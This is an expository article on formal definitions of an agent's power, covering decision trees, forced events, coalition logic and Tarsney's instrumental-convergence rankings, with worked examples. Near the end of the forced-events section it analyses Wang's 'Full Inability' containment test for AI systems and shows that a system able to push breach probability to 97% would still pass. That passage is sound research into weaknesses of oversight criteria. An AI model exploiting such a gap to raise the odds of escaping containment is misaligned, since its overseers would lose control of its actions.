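# Formal measures of an agent's power over future outcomes and how they rank situations

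## Situations, strategies and what it means to rank them by power

In decision theory, and in the part of AI safety research that borrows from it, an agent's power is its ability to influence what happens. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over possible outcomes. However, it can be unclear which of two ranges is wider. Suppose one member of a hiring committee can veto any one of four candidates, and a member of another committee can improve the odds of any one candidate. Both have some control over who gets the job, but it isn't obvious which has more. The formal definitions of power do not all answer such questions in the same way.

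### Trees, strategies and lotteries

The usual model of a situation is a decision tree, a diagram that starts at one point and branches until it reaches final outcomes. At a choice node, the agent picks the branch. At a chance node, each branch has a fixed probability. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) gives a formal definition in which exactly one path leads from the starting node to any other node, so every node, together with everything after it, is a smaller tree. A "situation" here means such a tree, made up of a point from which the agent still has choices to make and everything that could follow.

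The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she can either book Bangkok or enter a prize draw. In the draw, she wins a trip to Cardiff with probability 1/2, and otherwise gets a voucher for her choice of Amsterdam or Bangkok. Her decision tree has two choice nodes with one chance node between them.

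A strategy specifies what to do at every choice node the agent might reach. The number of strategies grows quickly because a strategy can respond differently to different events. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives the example of a walk in the Lake District, where the walker can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast and then take a waterproof or leave it at home. Even this small problem has six strategies: two without the newspaper and four with it, since the walker can decide separately for a forecast of rain and a forecast of no rain.

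Once the agent fixes a strategy, the outcome depends only on chance, so each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The traveller has three strategies in which she does not randomize her choices.

| Strategy | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book Bangkok | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Enter the draw, fall back on Amsterdam | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
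| Enter the draw, fall back on Bangkok | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

The last column relies on a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. In the encyclopedia's example, Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok gets 3/4 because the traveller finds a sure trip there exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. An expected-utility maximizer follows a strategy that makes this sum as large as possible, so the traveller enters the draw with Bangkok as her fallback.

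She can reach the same answer by working backwards, a procedure Hammond sets out for finite trees. At the last choice node, her best option is Bangkok, worth 3/4. The chance node before it is worth the average of 1 and 3/4, which is 7/8. At the first node, she compares 7/8 with the 3/4 from booking outright.

A second traveller with the opposite tastes faces the same tree, valuing Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 0. This traveller books Bangkok, because the two strategies that use the draw are worth only 1/2 and 3/8. The situation is therefore worth 3/4 to the second traveller and 7/8 to the first, even though both can do exactly the same things in it. A notion of power for agents with unknown goals has to start from what they can do.

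### The available set

A situation's available set is the set of all lotteries that an agent can obtain from it, including random mixtures. For example, if the traveller tosses a fair coin to decide between the first two strategies in the table, she gets Amsterdam with probability 1/4, Bangkok with probability 1/2 and Cardiff with probability 1/4.

Economists represent lotteries over three outcomes as points in a Marschak triangle. Each corner represents certainty of one outcome. A point on an edge is a lottery between two outcomes, and a point in the interior gives all three some chance. The closer a point is to a corner, the more probable that corner's outcome is. The traveller's first strategy is at the Bangkok corner, the second is halfway along the edge from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the third is halfway along the edge from Bangkok to Cardiff. Mixtures of these three strategies fill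 the triangle between them, which covers a quarter of the whole.

As Tarsney points out, the available set of any finite tree is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and includes its own boundary, so every utility function has a best lottery in it. Lotteries of equal expected utility lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle, and changing the utility function tilts those lines. The best lottery is the point of the available set farthest across the lines in the direction of higher utility. This point is a corner of the set, unless several lotteries tie for best, in which case they form an edge.

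If a situation is described by its available set, two trees that offer the same lotteries count as the same situation, even if their choices and chances are arranged differently. Ignoring the arrangement makes no difference for an expected-utility maximizer that can rely on itself to carry out its plans. The encyclopedia discusses Ulysses as an agent who cannot. He nominally has three strategies as he nears the Sirens: have the crew tie him to the mast, sail past unbound and stay on the island, or sail past unbound and carry on home. But he knows that the song will change what he wants, so the third is not really open to him. Tarsney sets this problem aside by assuming that agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximizing them.

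Any statement about how much power an agent has is also relative to a model, that is, to the branches and outcomes that somebody thought to include. This second dependence is harder to assume away. Hammond tells the same story (with the hero's Greek name, Odysseus) as a series of growing trees. In the first tree, the sailors do not know about the Sirens. The sorceress Circe then tells Odysseus about stopping the crew's ears with wax, and then about the mast, and each piece of advice adds branches.

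### Forcing an event

An event is a set of outcomes. In the traveller's case, "a trip to a European city" is the event that contains Amsterdam and Cardiff. A proper event contains at least one outcome but not all of them, which excludes the impossible event and the certain event.

An agent can force an event if some strategy gives that event probability 1. When other agents also move in the tree, the strategy has to work whatever they do. The traveller can force Bangkok by booking it. She can also force a European city by entering the draw with Amsterdam as her fallback, even though she cannot give either Amsterdam or Cardiff a probability above 1/2. So an agent may be able to force an event without being able to force any single outcome in it. However, an agent who can force an outcome can force every event that contains it.

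Absolute power is the ability to force any single outcome. With random mixing, an agent with absolute power can obtain every lottery, so in the three-outcome picture its available set is the entire triangle. No situation can be better for any expected-utility maximizer, since the agent can get its favourite outcome for certain. Tarsney treats absolute power as an idealization that is arguably impossible if one describes outcomes finely enough. The opposite extreme is a situation with only one available lottery, where nothing the agent does makes any difference. Hardly anyone would dispute how these two extremes rank, but there are disputes about how to rank the situations between them.

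### Rankings and measures

A ranking is complete if, for any two items, it ranks one above the other or ties them. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doubt about completeness with two improvements to the world: two more people learning to read, and two more people living to sixty. It is questionable whether an agent should be able to compare them. An unranked pair differs from a tie because any small increase in the power of one of two tied situations puts it ahead, while a small increase in one of two unranked situations may leave them unranked.

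A numerical measure assigns a number to each situation, and since any two numbers can be compared, it always produces a complete ranking. Conversely, the items in a finite set can be numbered to match any ranking that is complete and transitive (if the first item is at least as high as the second and the second at least as high as the third, then the first is at least as high as the third). But these numbers carry only the order, so arithmetic on them can mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, an even gamble between prizes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and so appears to beat an even gamble between prizes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the top prize is numbered 10 instead of 5, the prizes stay in the same order, but the second gamble averages 5 and appears better.

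Many interesting choices are risky. To decide whether an even chance of a commanding position amounts to more power than the certainty of a modest one, a researcher needs a measure that shows how much situations differ in power, as well as how they rank.

### Three test situations

Three situations serve as test cases for every definition of power below. They can be pictured as variations on a raffle in which each outcome starts with one ticket.

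In the sure-choice case, chance plays no role. The agent can force any one of k outcomes, and no others are possible. It has no choice when k is 1, and absolute power when the k outcomes are all the outcomes under consideration.

Tarsney constructed the other two cases for any number of outcomes, but here there are always four. In the exclusion case, the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and one of the other three is then drawn at random, each with probability 1/3. The agent can therefore force any event that contains three of the four outcomes by ruling out the fourth, but it cannot force any smaller event.

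In the boost case, the agent tears up no tickets and gives two extra ones to one outcome of its choosing. That outcome then has three of the six tickets and probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6. Since every outcome keeps at least one ticket whatever the agent does, the agent cannot force any proper event.

The exclusion and boost cases are numerical versions of the two committee members from the beginning. With four outcomes, the triangle of lotteries becomes a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The four exclusion lotteries lie at the centres of its faces. The four boost lotteries lie strictly inside, each a third of the way from the centre of the pyramid to one of its corners. With all mixtures of these lotteries included, each available set is a small tetrahedron. The two tetrahedra are the same size, but one is upside down relative to the other. Neither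 contains the other, and their size gives no reason to prefer one. They differ in the kind of control they offer. Exclusion guarantees that one bad thing will not happen, while boost gives a better chance, but no guarantee, that one good thing will.

### The random agent

Researchers in AI safety want to rank situations by power mainly because it might help them predict AI systems' choices. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would choose many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence or gathering resources. If power is such a goal, one could predict something about an AI system's choices without knowing its final goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), who doubts the arguments for AI catastrophe that rest on this idea, separates two claims within it: that power would help an agent achieve most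 goals, and that agents will in fact pursue it. Both claims are imprecise without a way to tell which situations contain more power.

A measure of power can also be part of an AI system's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out axioms for such a measure, a number that expresses how much power a person has. A partial ranking would be awkward for this purpose, since a system that maximizes an objective has to be able to compare any two situations it could bring about.

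To make the predictive claim testable, Tarsney replaces "agents with most goals" with a random agent. This agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution over all the ways of giving each outcome a number between 0 and 1. When two options are equally good, it picks either with equal probability. The distribution has to meet three conditions.

- It is *symmetric*: swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is. An agent that values Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff at 0, 3/4 and 1 is exactly as likely as one with the same three numbers in any of the other five orders.
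- It is *regular*: every region of possible utility functions that has positive volume also has positive probability. No sort of taste is excluded in advance.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the chance that all outcomes get the same utility is zero. A system indifferent to everything would have no goals, and Tarsney does not count it as a genuine agent.

These conditions allow the utilities of different outcomes to depend on one another, and they allow some utility functions to be more likely than others. The distribution could consist almost entirely of agents who love a single outcome and care little for the rest, or of agents who are content with nearly anything. The random agent represents ignorance about goals. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems are close to random, so whether such systems will seek power is a separate question.

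Instrumental convergence has three strengths, each defined by a random agent's choice between two situations. A ranking is *weakly* convergent if, whenever it places one situation at least as high as another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. It is *strictly* convergent if, whenever it places one situation above another, a random agent is more likely to choose the higher one. It is *absolutely* convergent if, whenever it places one situation above another, a random agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform.

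The three destinations show the difference. A random agent is, by symmetry, equally likely to choose a sure trip to Amsterdam or a sure trip to Bangkok, so a weakly convergent ranking may place them level, but no strictly convergent ranking can place one above the other. When the options are a sure trip to Amsterdam and a free choice between Amsterdam and Bangkok, agents that prefer Bangkok take the free choice, while agents that prefer Amsterdam are indifferent and choose each option with probability 1/2. If exact ties between the two cities have probability zero, a random agent takes the free choice with probability 3/4, which satisfies strict convergence but not absolute convergence. When the options are a free choice among all three cities and a raffle that gives each a 1/3 chance, any agent that does not value the cities equally takes the free choice with probability 1, because it values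 its favourite above their average.

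## Forcing an event against chance and against other agents

The simplest way to rank situations is by what the agent can guarantee, ignoring degrees of probability. The agent's power is then the list of events it can force. Game theorists and logicians have studied such lists since the 1980s, mostly for situations with several agents, where "guarantee" needs a careful definition.

### Moving first and moving second

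In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time. The matcher wins if both coins show the same face, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Neither player can force a win, because whichever face one plays, the other may play the face that beats it. Either player could win every time if they saw the other's coin before choosing.

Game theory has a term for each of these abilities. A player is *alpha-effective* for an event if it has one strategy that produces the event whatever the others do. A player is *beta-effective* for an event if, for each combination of strategies the others might choose, it has some strategy that produces the event. An alpha-effective player can choose its strategy without knowing what the others will do, while a beta-effective player may need to know their strategies first. Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because a strategy that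 works whatever the others do is a successful response to each of their choices. The converse fails in matching pennies, where both players are beta-effective for winning but neither is alpha-effective. "Forcing" an event here always means alpha-effectivity.

The same difference arises when the outcome depends only on the agent's choice and chance. A gambler can force a correct call of a coin toss after seeing the coin land, but not before the toss. A decision tree already distinguishes the two cases by placing the choice node before or after the chance node.

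Randomizing helps the players of matching pennies, but it does not let either of them force a win. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p. The coins then match with probability p if the other player chooses heads and 1 − p if the other player chooses tails. The matcher can guarantee only the smaller of these probabilities, which is largest, at 1/2, when p is 1/2. The mismatcher can also guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning by tossing a fair coin, so neither player can guarantee more than 1/2.

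When players can randomize, the order in which they commit also stops mattering. A matcher who knows that the other player is tossing a fair coin, but not how it will land, still wins only half the time. This is a case of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers every finite game between two players with exactly opposed interests. Alpha- and beta-effectivity thus differ in what players can make certain, but not in the highest probability they can secure by randomizing.

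### From committees to coalition logic

These lists can be written mathematically as an effectivity function, which assigns to each coalition, or group of agents, the events its members can force by acting together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced it in 1982 to study voting strategies in committees. Forcing an event means ruling out every outcome outside it. In *Power in Game Forms*, Miller (2007) distinguishes two degrees of this ability. A coalition has preclusive power if it has a strategy that rules out at least one outcome, and affirmative power if it has a strategy that rules out all but one. The agent in the exclusion case has only preclusive power.

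An agent that can force an event can also force any larger set of outcomes that contains it, so even an agent that can't rule out any outcome has the set of all outcomes on its list of forced events. The encyclopedia's example is the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, where six countries held 17 votes and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 to pass. No country held more than 4 votes, so none could pass or block a proposal alone, and each country's list contains only the set of all outcomes.

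Pauly's *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) turned these lists into a formal language, later known as coalition logic. Its basic formula means that a given coalition is alpha-effective for a given proposition. His *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) proves which lists can come from a game. No coalition can force the impossible, and every coalition can force the set of all outcomes. A coalition that can force an event can also force any larger event that contains it. If two coalitions without common members can each force an event, then together they can force both. All the agents together can force any event whose opposite is not already inevitable. Any lists that meet these conditions describe some game, although later researchers had to add a condition for games with infinitely many outcomes. Anyone interested only in what coalitions can guarantee can therefore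 work with the lists and ignore the moves.

If a coalition can force an event, the remaining agents cannot force its opposite, since otherwise both could happen at once. The converse does not hold. In matching pennies, the matcher cannot force a match, and the mismatcher cannot force a mismatch.

Coalition logic covers what agents can force in a single move. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) describes alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed, as an extension of coalition logic over time. Alternating-time temporal logic can express that a coalition has a strategy for eventually reaching some state, or for avoiding it forever.

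### Games without a last round

When play can go on for ever, "certain" can mean several things. Suppose two players choose moves simultaneously, round after round, and one of them is trying to reach a target. de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, distinguish three degrees of success:

- The player wins *surely* if some strategy reaches the target in every possible course of play.
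- The player wins *almost surely* if some strategy reaches it with probability 1, whatever the opponent does.
- The player wins *limit-surely* if, for every ε above zero, some strategy reaches it with probability greater than 1 − ε, whatever the opponent does.

The game of left-or-right shows the difference between sure and almost-sure winning. In each round, one player throws a snowball at the left or right window while the other stands behind one of them. The thrower wins when a snowball hits the other player. For any fixed sequence of throws, the other player could stand behind the opposite window every time, so the thrower cannot win surely. However, a thrower who tosses a coin to pick the window hits with probability 1/2 in each round. The chance of missing n times in a row is 1/2 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows. An endless run of misses is therefore possible but has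 probability zero, so the thrower wins almost surely.

The game of hide-or-run shows the difference between almost-sure and limit-sure winning. A runner hides behind a hill and wants to get home, and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws. If the runner runs while the opponent waits, the runner gets home. If the runner runs while the opponent throws, the runner loses. If the runner hides while the opponent throws, the runner can then get home safely. If the runner hides while the opponent waits, they play another round.

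With a deadline of one round, this is matching pennies again, and the runner can guarantee success with probability 1/2. For longer deadlines, let v be the probability of success the runner can guarantee in the rounds left after the current one. A runner who hides with probability h succeeds with probability h against a throw and (1 − h) + hv against a wait. The two are equal when h = 1/(2 − v), which is also the probability of success the runner can guarantee from the current round. Starting from v = 0, when no rounds are left, this gives 1/2 for one round, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three, and n/(n + 1) for n rounds.

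Without a deadline, the runner can come as close to 1 as it likes by running with the same small probability ε in every round. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, work this out. Against such a runner, the opponent can do no better than to throw with some constant probability x. The runner's chance P of getting home then satisfies

P = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)P.

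The terms stand for running past a waiting opponent, hiding from a throw, and starting over. Solving for P gives

P = 1 − εx / (ε + x − εx),

which is lowest when the opponent throws at once (x = 1) and is then exactly 1 − ε. So a runner who runs 1% of the time gets home with probability at least 99%.

But no strategy guarantees probability 1. If the runner never runs, the opponent can wait forever. If the runner has a positive chance of running in some round, the opponent can save the snowball for that round and hit with positive probability. Getting close to probability 1 also takes time, since a runner who runs with probability 1% each round against an opponent who only waits needs 100 rounds on average. De Alfaro and colleagues show that sure winning has a limit on the number of rounds and almost-sure winning has a limit on the expected number, but limit-sure winning may have neither.

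They also note that almost-sure and limit-sure winning do not differ when chance is the only opponent. In a game tree that ends after a fixed number of moves, all three degrees coincide, because with finitely many courses of play, any possible failure has a positive probability against some opponent, and some strategy always achieves the best possible guarantee. The test cases here are of this kind, so their scores do not depend on which degree counts as forcing. Hide-or-run, however, raises a doubt about counting only certainty. Doing so treats the runner, who can secure any probability of getting home below 1, the same as a player of matching pennies, because neither can force a win.

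### What an action leaves open to others

A list of the events an agent can force can also leave out exactly which outcomes each action keeps possible. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power. An *alpha power* of a coalition is any event that one of its actions guarantees. An *actual power* is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once the coalition has taken some action. Johan van Benthem, Nick Bezhanishvili and Sebastian Enqvist had earlier studied actual powers under the name "basic powers".

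In Chen and colleagues' example, two robots control a warehouse gate and send their commands at the same time. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or delegate. The junior robot can only say "open" or "close", and its command counts only if the senior robot delegates. In a variant, delegation is broken, and the gate closes whenever the senior robot tries to delegate.

| Senior robot | Delegation works | Delegation is broken |
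|---|---|---|
| Alpha powers | {closed}, {open}, {closed, open} | {closed}, {open}, {closed, open} |
| Actual powers | {closed}, {open}, {closed, open} | {closed}, {open} |

The alpha powers are the same in both columns. With broken delegation, {closed, open} is an alpha power only because adding outcomes to an alpha power always gives another alpha power. With working delegation, the robot has an action that lets its colleague bring about either outcome. Adding outcomes to the actual powers gives the alpha powers, but, as the table shows, the actual powers cannot be recovered from the alpha powers.

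Whether the ability to delegate makes the senior robot more powerful depends on what the power is used for. The robot can already put the gate in either position, so delegating helps it pursue its own goals only if the junior robot knows something it does not, such as whether a truck is waiting outside. Delegation makes a large difference to the junior robot. Actual powers therefore suit questions about what an agent leaves to others. Chen and colleagues point to Socially Friendly Coalition Logic, which can express that a coalition guarantees one thing while leaving the other agents able to bring about each of several alternatives.

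Their main result for two agents is a counterpart of Pauly's theorem that gives the conditions under which a list of actual powers can come from a game. These conditions are too weak for three or more agents, because the powers of overlapping coalitions must also be consistent with each other. A follow-up paper, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026), extends the result to any finite number of agents. The extension includes games in which agents cannot always combine their actions freely, as when either of two people can take the only chair but both cannot.

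### Ranking by forced events

Situation A ranks at least as high as situation B if the agent can force from A every event it can force from B, and higher if it can also force an event from A that it can't force from B. This ranking is partial. If one agent can force only events that include Amsterdam and another only events that include Bangkok, neither agent's set of events contains the other's. Miller notes that coalitions can't always be compared by inclusion either, although a coalition is always at least as powerful as any smaller one within it.

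The four outcomes in the exclusion and boost cases form 16 events, counting the empty one. In the exclusion case, the agent can force five of these events (the four with three outcomes and the one with all four). In the boost case, it can force only the event with all four outcomes, so the exclusion case ranks higher.

An agent who only watches a raffle with one ticket for each of the four outcomes has no influence. This agent also forces only the event that contains all four outcomes, so the boost case ties with having no influence. Actual powers give the same result if chance counts as another player, because all four outcomes remain possible for both the spectator and the booster, whichever outcome the booster favours.

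This tie is hard to accept. Even if the agent could add 96 tickets instead of two, giving its chosen outcome 97 of the 100 tickets, the agent would still rank level with the spectator. An agent that could remove a single outcome from a list of a thousand would rank above both.

The best defence of the ranking is that the remaining uncertainty might not be chance. If an adversary picks the winning ticket, the booster's extra tickets do not help, but an excluded outcome stays excluded. Researchers who study these games often have such cases in mind. For example, an engineer trying to prove that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits may not want to assume anything about how the machine's surroundings will behave. The defence does not apply to raffles, where the probabilities are known.

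The ranking of the two cases also depends on the probability threshold. Suppose an event counts as within the agent's power if the agent can give it a probability of at least 1/2. The booster can do this for any single outcome, and hence for all 15 non-empty events. The excluder can give a single outcome a probability of at most 1/3, but it can give any two outcomes a combined probability of 2/3 by excluding one of the others. It therefore has 11 events within its power, all of which are also within the booster's, so the boost case now ranks higher.

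### Events that would have happened anyway

A second problem concerns agents that have no power. In the sure-choice case with k equal to 1, outcome 1 happens whatever the agent does, so by definition the agent forces outcome 1 and every other event that contains it. The agent therefore forces eight events, while the booster forces one. The ranking places an agent with no choice above one that can triple an outcome's probability relative to each of the others.

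Measuring power by the events an agent can force also ranks equally helpless agents differently, placing a spectator of a predetermined result above a spectator of a raffle. Tarsney models a destroyed agent as one with a single available lottery. Under this measure, a destroyed agent would have more power the more predictable the world was without that agent.

One reply is that an agent controls an event only if it can also avoid the event. Avoiding an event could mean ensuring that it does not happen, or only leaving it uncertain. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) provides terms for the first, stricter reading by sorting a coalition's relation to a proposition into four classes, according to whether the coalition can force the proposition and whether it can force its negation.

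| Class | Can force the proposition | Can force its negation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Control | yes | yes | A dictator, on any question the dictator decides |
| Positive Determination | yes | no | One of several monitors, each able to trigger an emergency shutdown |
| Adverse Determination | no | yes | A member of a board that can pass a motion only unanimously |
| Full Inability | no | no | Either player in matching pennies, on whether the coins match |

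Wang wants to separate Full Inability from Adverse Determination, which both count as inability in a logic that records only whether a coalition can force something. A board member with a veto, for example, cannot force a motion through but can block it. The classes do not solve the problem of inevitable events, however. Every agent can force an event that is bound to happen, and none can prevent it, so it falls under Positive Determination. If the shutdown were going to happen anyway, a bystander would be in the same class as the monitor with a hand on the switch.

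Counting only Full Control removes the inevitable events, but it also puts the excluder level with a spectator. The excluder can prevent any one outcome but cannot guarantee that any particular outcome happens, so it has Full Control over nothing. The weaker reading works better because it gives the excluder control over the event {1, 2, 3}, which the excluder can make certain by ruling out outcome 4 or leave uncertain by ruling out a different outcome. The table compares the readings for four outcomes.

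| Situation | Events forced | Forced but not inevitable | Full Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure choice among all four outcomes | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Sure choice between outcomes 1 and 2 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Outcome 1 happens regardless | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusion case | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Boost case | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal raffle, no influence | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, every agent without influence scores zero and the exclusion case still ranks above them. More pairs are unranked, though, because the ranking compares the events themselves and not just how many there are. If we compare all forced events, a sure choice between outcomes 1 and 2 ranks above the exclusion case. Once we leave out the inevitable ones, the two are unranked, because {1, 2, 3} is inevitable for the agent choosing between 1 and 2 but not for the excluder. This seems right, because an agent that cares only about outcome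 4 would rather be the excluder, who can leave that outcome a 1/3 chance, than have a sure choice between two outcomes it does not want.

The booster still ties with the spectator under either reading. The tie matters because Wang proposes Full Inability as a test of whether an AI system is properly contained. To pass, the system must be unable to force a breach and also unable to guarantee that none occurs, because it could use the second ability as leverage. Wang's models contain no probabilities. If we treat chance as another player in them, a system that could raise the probability of a breach to 97%, but could never make a breach certain or rule one out, would pass the test.

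## Ranking situations by the lotteries they make available

Comparing the sets of lotteries available to an agent, instead of the events the agent can force, takes account of probabilities below 1 and so distinguishes the booster from the spectator. Tarsney defines two such rankings.

Situation A ranks at least as high as situation B by *inclusion* if A's set of available lotteries contains B's, and higher if A's set also contains a lottery that B's lacks. A ranks higher than B by *interiority* if B's set lies inside A's without touching its boundary. Both rankings are partial, and neither requires a numerical measure of an agent's power.

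### Inclusion

The traveller's tree ranks above a situation in which she can only book Bangkok, because from the tree she can also enter the prize draw.

Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that inclusion is weakly convergent, and that its strict version is strictly but not absolutely convergent. To see why, suppose first that A's set contains B's. Whatever the agent's utility function, its best lottery in B is also available in A, so A is worth at least as much to it. A random agent therefore either prefers A or is indifferent and picks at random. If s is the probability that it strictly prefers A, it chooses A with probability

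s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2,

which is never below 1/2. This proves weak convergence.

Suppose that A's set also contains a lottery x that is not in B's. B's set is convex and includes its boundary, so a straight line can separate x from it (with more than three outcomes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). Lines of equal expected utility can have any tilt, so some utility function gives x a higher expected utility than every lottery in B's set. Let δ be the gap between x and the best of those lotteries. Changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 changes every lottery's expected utility by less than δ/2, so x stays ahead. The utility functions that rank x above every lottery in B's set therefore fill a region of positive volume. By regularity, this region has positive probability, so s is above zero and a random agent chooses A with probability above 1/2.

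Absolute convergence fails because some agents gain nothing from the extra lotteries. For example, a traveller who likes Bangkok best is as happy with the Bangkok booking as with the whole tree of options.

The separating line also proves the converse. If B's set contains a lottery that A's lacks, some utility function gives that lottery a higher value than anything in A's set. So A's set includes B's exactly when, for every utility function, the highest expected utility available in A is at least as high as in B. The general theorem behind this uses a set's support function, which gives the farthest the set extends in each direction. *Support Functions* (Border, 2019) shows that a closed convex set consists of exactly the points within all these limits. If we treat directions as utility functions, the support function gives the highest expected utility each possible agent can get in a situation,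 and these values together determine the available set.

Inclusion therefore leaves two situations unranked exactly when some utility functions strictly favour one and some strictly favour the other. The exclusion and boost cases are an example. The excluder can obtain any lottery that gives no outcome a probability above 1/3, and the booster can obtain any lottery that gives every outcome a probability of at least 1/6. An agent that wants one particular outcome would rather be the booster, while an agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome would rather be the excluder.

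The two situations remain unranked even if the number of tickets on the booster's chosen outcome rises to 97 of the 100. The booster still cannot reduce any outcome's probability below 1/100, so an agent that wants only to avoid one outcome succeeds with probability 0.99 as the booster and with certainty as the excluder.

### Interiority

Two situations in which an agent chooses one of three outcomes to favour illustrate interiority. In the first, the favoured outcome gets probability 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each. In the second, the favoured outcome gets 0.4 and the others get 0.3 each. With random mixing, each available set is a triangle. The first contains every lottery that gives each outcome at least 0.2, and the second every lottery that gives each at least 0.3, so the second triangle lies inside the first without touching its sides. An agent in the first situation can reproduce the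 lottery (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) by favouring the first outcome half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

For any utility function, the first situation is worth more than the second by

0.3 × (highest utility − average utility).

This is positive unless the agent values all three outcomes equally. The traveller who values Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff at 0, 3/4 and 1 would get 0.75 in the first situation and 0.625 in the second.

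Tarsney's Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. Suppose that B's set lies in the interior of A's, and let b be the agent's best lottery in B. Every lottery close enough to b is then also available in A. Moreover, b gives every outcome some probability, because a lottery that gave an outcome none would lie on an edge of the triangle of all lotteries and so couldn't be in the interior of A's set. The agent can therefore move a little probability from its least favourite outcome to its favourite and still have a lottery that is available in A. This new lottery is better than b unless the agent values all outcomes equally. A random agent does so with probability 0, so it chooses A with probability 1.

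Conversely, if some lottery b in B is not in the interior of A's set, then some non-uniform utility function does at least as well in B as in A. If b is outside A's set, some utility function ranks b above everything in A, as before. If b is on the boundary, some line through b has all of A's set on one side. A utility function whose lines of equal expected utility run parallel to this line, with expected utility increasing away from A's set, ranks nothing in A above b. So every non-uniform utility function does strictly better in A exactly when every lottery in B is in the interior of A's set.

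Neither proof uses the symmetry condition. Proposition 1 needs regularity only for its strict part, and Proposition 2 needs only that the agent is almost surely not indifferent to everything. The predictions therefore hold even if a designer knows that an agent probably prefers Amsterdam. But they are this robust because the relations rank so few pairs of situations.

### When the agent can already force an event

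Absolute power makes every lottery available, so it ranks above every other situation by inclusion. By interiority, it ranks above only those situations where the agent cannot force any proper event.

To see why, suppose that an agent in B can force the event "Amsterdam or Cardiff". Some lottery in B then gives Bangkok probability zero. This lottery lies on an edge of the big triangle, so it cannot be in the interior of any available set, and no situation ranks above B by interiority. In terms of goals, a situation ranks above B only if it is better for every agent that is not indifferent to everything. An agent that wants only to avoid Bangkok can already do so for certain in B, so no situation is better for it.

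The table applies both relations to situations with four outcomes. The first two columns compare each situation with absolute power, and the last two compare it with an equal raffle that the agent only watches.

| Situation | Absolute power ranks higher, by inclusion | Absolute power ranks higher, by interiority | Ranks above the raffle, by inclusion | Ranks above the raffle, by interiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
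| Sure choice between outcomes 1 and 2 | yes | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| Outcome 1 happens regardless | yes | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| Exclusion case | yes | unranked | yes | yes |
| Boost case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal raffle, no influence | yes | yes | tie | unranked |

Both relations now place the booster above the spectator. The list of forced events ranked an agent stuck with outcome 1 above the booster, but these relations leave that pair unranked, because an agent that wants outcome 1 would rather have it for certain than with probability 1/2.

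The unranked entries in the second column look odd when the agent has no power. Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent's only available lottery is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The agent cannot change the probabilities, yet absolute power does not rank above its situation by interiority. If the only lottery were (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), absolute power would rank above it, even though the agent would be just as powerless. As with the list of forced events, the difference comes from an event the agent does not influence: under the first lottery, one of the first two outcomes is certain to happen.

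This result depends on agents that value the first two outcomes equally and the third less. If exact ties have probability zero, a random agent chooses absolute power over (1/2, 1/2, 0) with probability 1, even though interiority does not rank the pair. However, Tarsney's conditions allow ties. Half of all agents could value two outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, with each outcome equally likely to be the one valued at 0. One agent in six would then be fully satisfied with the lottery, and a random agent would choose it over absolute power with probability at least 1/12.

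We can build a distribution like this for any pair that interiority leaves unranked by giving some probability to the utility function under which the agent gains nothing and to its rearrangements. Interiority is therefore the widest possible absolutely convergent ranking, meaning that no ranking that covers more pairs can predict a random agent's choice with certainty under every permitted distribution.

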